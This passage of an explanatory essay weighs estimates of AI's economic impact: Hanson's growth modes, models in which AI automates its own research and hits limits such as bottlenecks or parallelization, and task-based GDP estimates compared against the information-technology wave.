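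Hanson's curve fits the past with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single smoothly accelerating curve. But Hanson's curve has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. It forecast less well when Hanson refitted it using only data up to 1900, predicting that output would grow 22-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold. A simpler sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth.

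In Hanson's formula, the economy grows at about half the new mode's rate halfway through a transition, so output should have been doubling roughly every 13 years around 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The acceleration that the preferred curve predicted had not arrived by then.

Roodman tested the main alternative to separate modes, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, with random shocks along the way. Taken literally, the fitted model predicts infinite world output around 2047. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the model's simulations, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, which favours Hanson's separate modes, but neither model predicted the recent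 slowdown.

The larger problem is that Hanson generalises from only two economic transitions. He adds a third by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, but brain size is not economic output. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to the two speed-ups in the table, gives a 95 percent interval for the next one of about 0.5 to 68,000 times. An interval that wide is almost useless as a forecast, even though the two observed values are fairly close together. In a later abstract of the paper, Hanson concludes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

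Growth modes also don't support a tenfold step between computing waves. Hanson found that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology changed it much, so mainframes, PCs and the internet all fall within one mode. His pattern implies that growth would speed up far more than tenfold if AI started a new mode, but it gives no estimate of AI's size otherwise.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

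Hanson's method relies on past transitions and doesn't require knowing what caused them. Other economists model a specific cause. In their models, AI takes over the research that improves AI, so one advance leads to the next.

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on two forces. Better AI supplies more research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. In a standard model, with *A* for the quality of AI and *R* for research effort, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to:

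*R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, research effort *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a constant rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

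For example, suppose that the first doubling of AI quality takes 12 months, and that each doubling also doubles research effort, which makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The first tenfold improvement takes about 30 months, the second 11 and the third 4, and in theory quality becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the boom fades.

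The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not rule out acceleration. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed to double a chip's density rose 18-fold, but this took about 25 doublings, so each needed only about 12 percent more effort than the one before. That would easily pass the test if doubling the density also doubled the research effort available. It does not, because chips don't do research themselves, but AI eventually may, which is why economists take the loop seriously.

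Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which a larger economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it met a limit outside the model, such as the energy supply.

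Most such models assume that adding researchers speeds up progress, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they know what to try next. A million copies of an AI researcher would face the same problem, and might also duplicate one another's work.

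Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools can raise this limit. If it rises as fast as research effort, the explosion proceeds as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell says economists have barely studied which case applies, and suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

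Tasks that AI cannot do may also slow progress. Jones (2025) models progress in a research field as depending on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people must still do the rest, research can be at most ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. In the example above, people's share would have to keep shrinking from 10 percent towards zero.

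METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help with research, suggests that the loop has started. It does not show whether λ is greater than β, because a single speed-up can happen either way. The feedback models therefore give no fixed size for the next wave. If the loop is strong, each tenfold step takes less time than the last, and it makes little sense to speak of separate waves. If it is weak, each step takes longer.

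### Adding up tasks

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on the economy is among the lowest. He estimated what share of the economy's costs comes from tasks that AI can profitably take over, then multiplied it by the average saving on those tasks. For example, if those tasks make up 5 percent of costs and AI does them 15 percent more cheaply, the whole economy becomes about 0.75 percent more productive.

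Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.7 percent over ten years, according to Wachter and Wachter. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives the corresponding rise in GDP as 0.9 to 1.6 percent, and lists other studies with estimates of up to 45 percent. It suggests that the lowest estimates have already been ruled out, because AI investment alone raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This argument confuses building data centres with benefiting from them. Construction adds to GDP while it lasts, even if nobody uses the building, whereas Acemoglu was estimating the benefit of using AI.

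A better objection is that the estimate is from 2024, before AI could complete software tasks that take a person a week. The method still works with new inputs. If AI took over tasks that make up 30 percent of costs and halved the cost of each, the gain would be 15 percent.

The White House chapter also gives a rough measure of the previous wave, a 2010 estimate that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14 percent. The table divides several estimates for AI by that figure.

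| Estimate | Extra GDP from AI | Compared with information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.9–1.6% | About 0.1 times |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further boom | 5% | 0.4 times |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), over ten years | 7% | 0.5 times |
| Wachter and Wachter, one further boom | 20% | 1.4 times |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024), over ten years | 20–45% | 1.4–3.2 times |
| Wachter and Wachter, two further booms | 58% | 4.2 times |

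The comparison favours information technology, which had decades to spread, while most of the AI estimates cover ten years or less. Even so, AI would have to raise GDP by 140 percent to be ten times as large as information technology, and all of these estimates are far lower. On Acemoglu's figures, AI would be about a tenth the size of the last wave.

Only full automation would make GDP 140 percent larger quickly. The White House chapter cites a 2001 estimate by Hanson that the economy would grow 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task, which would produce that increase in less than two and a half years. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, but that automating research alone might not be enough.

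Unless AI can do every task, the remaining tasks limit the gain. Suppose producing anything requires a fixed mix of tasks, and AI does half of them at almost no cost. If all the workers move to the other half, output doubles, but further improvements at the tasks AI already does can't raise it more. People then spend their money mainly on whatever still needs human work. Something similar happened to farming, which employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015.

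Wachter and Wachter's larger scenarios may overstate AI's share of the economy because they simply add AI output to everything else. If people want AI services and other goods in fairly fixed proportions, AI services will become cheap as they become plentiful, and their share may never reach 39 percent. Wachter and Wachter accept that AI-driven growth could stall for this reason, and treat that possibility as part of the uncertainty about whether further booms arrive.

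By the same reasoning, AI would have to take over 58 percent of today's work to raise GDP by 140 percent with a fixed mix of tasks. The next wave, if ten times larger again, would have to multiply GDP by another 15, which would leave people less than 3 percent of today's work. Jobs that the law reserves for people, or that customers want a person to do, could easily make up more than 3 percent.
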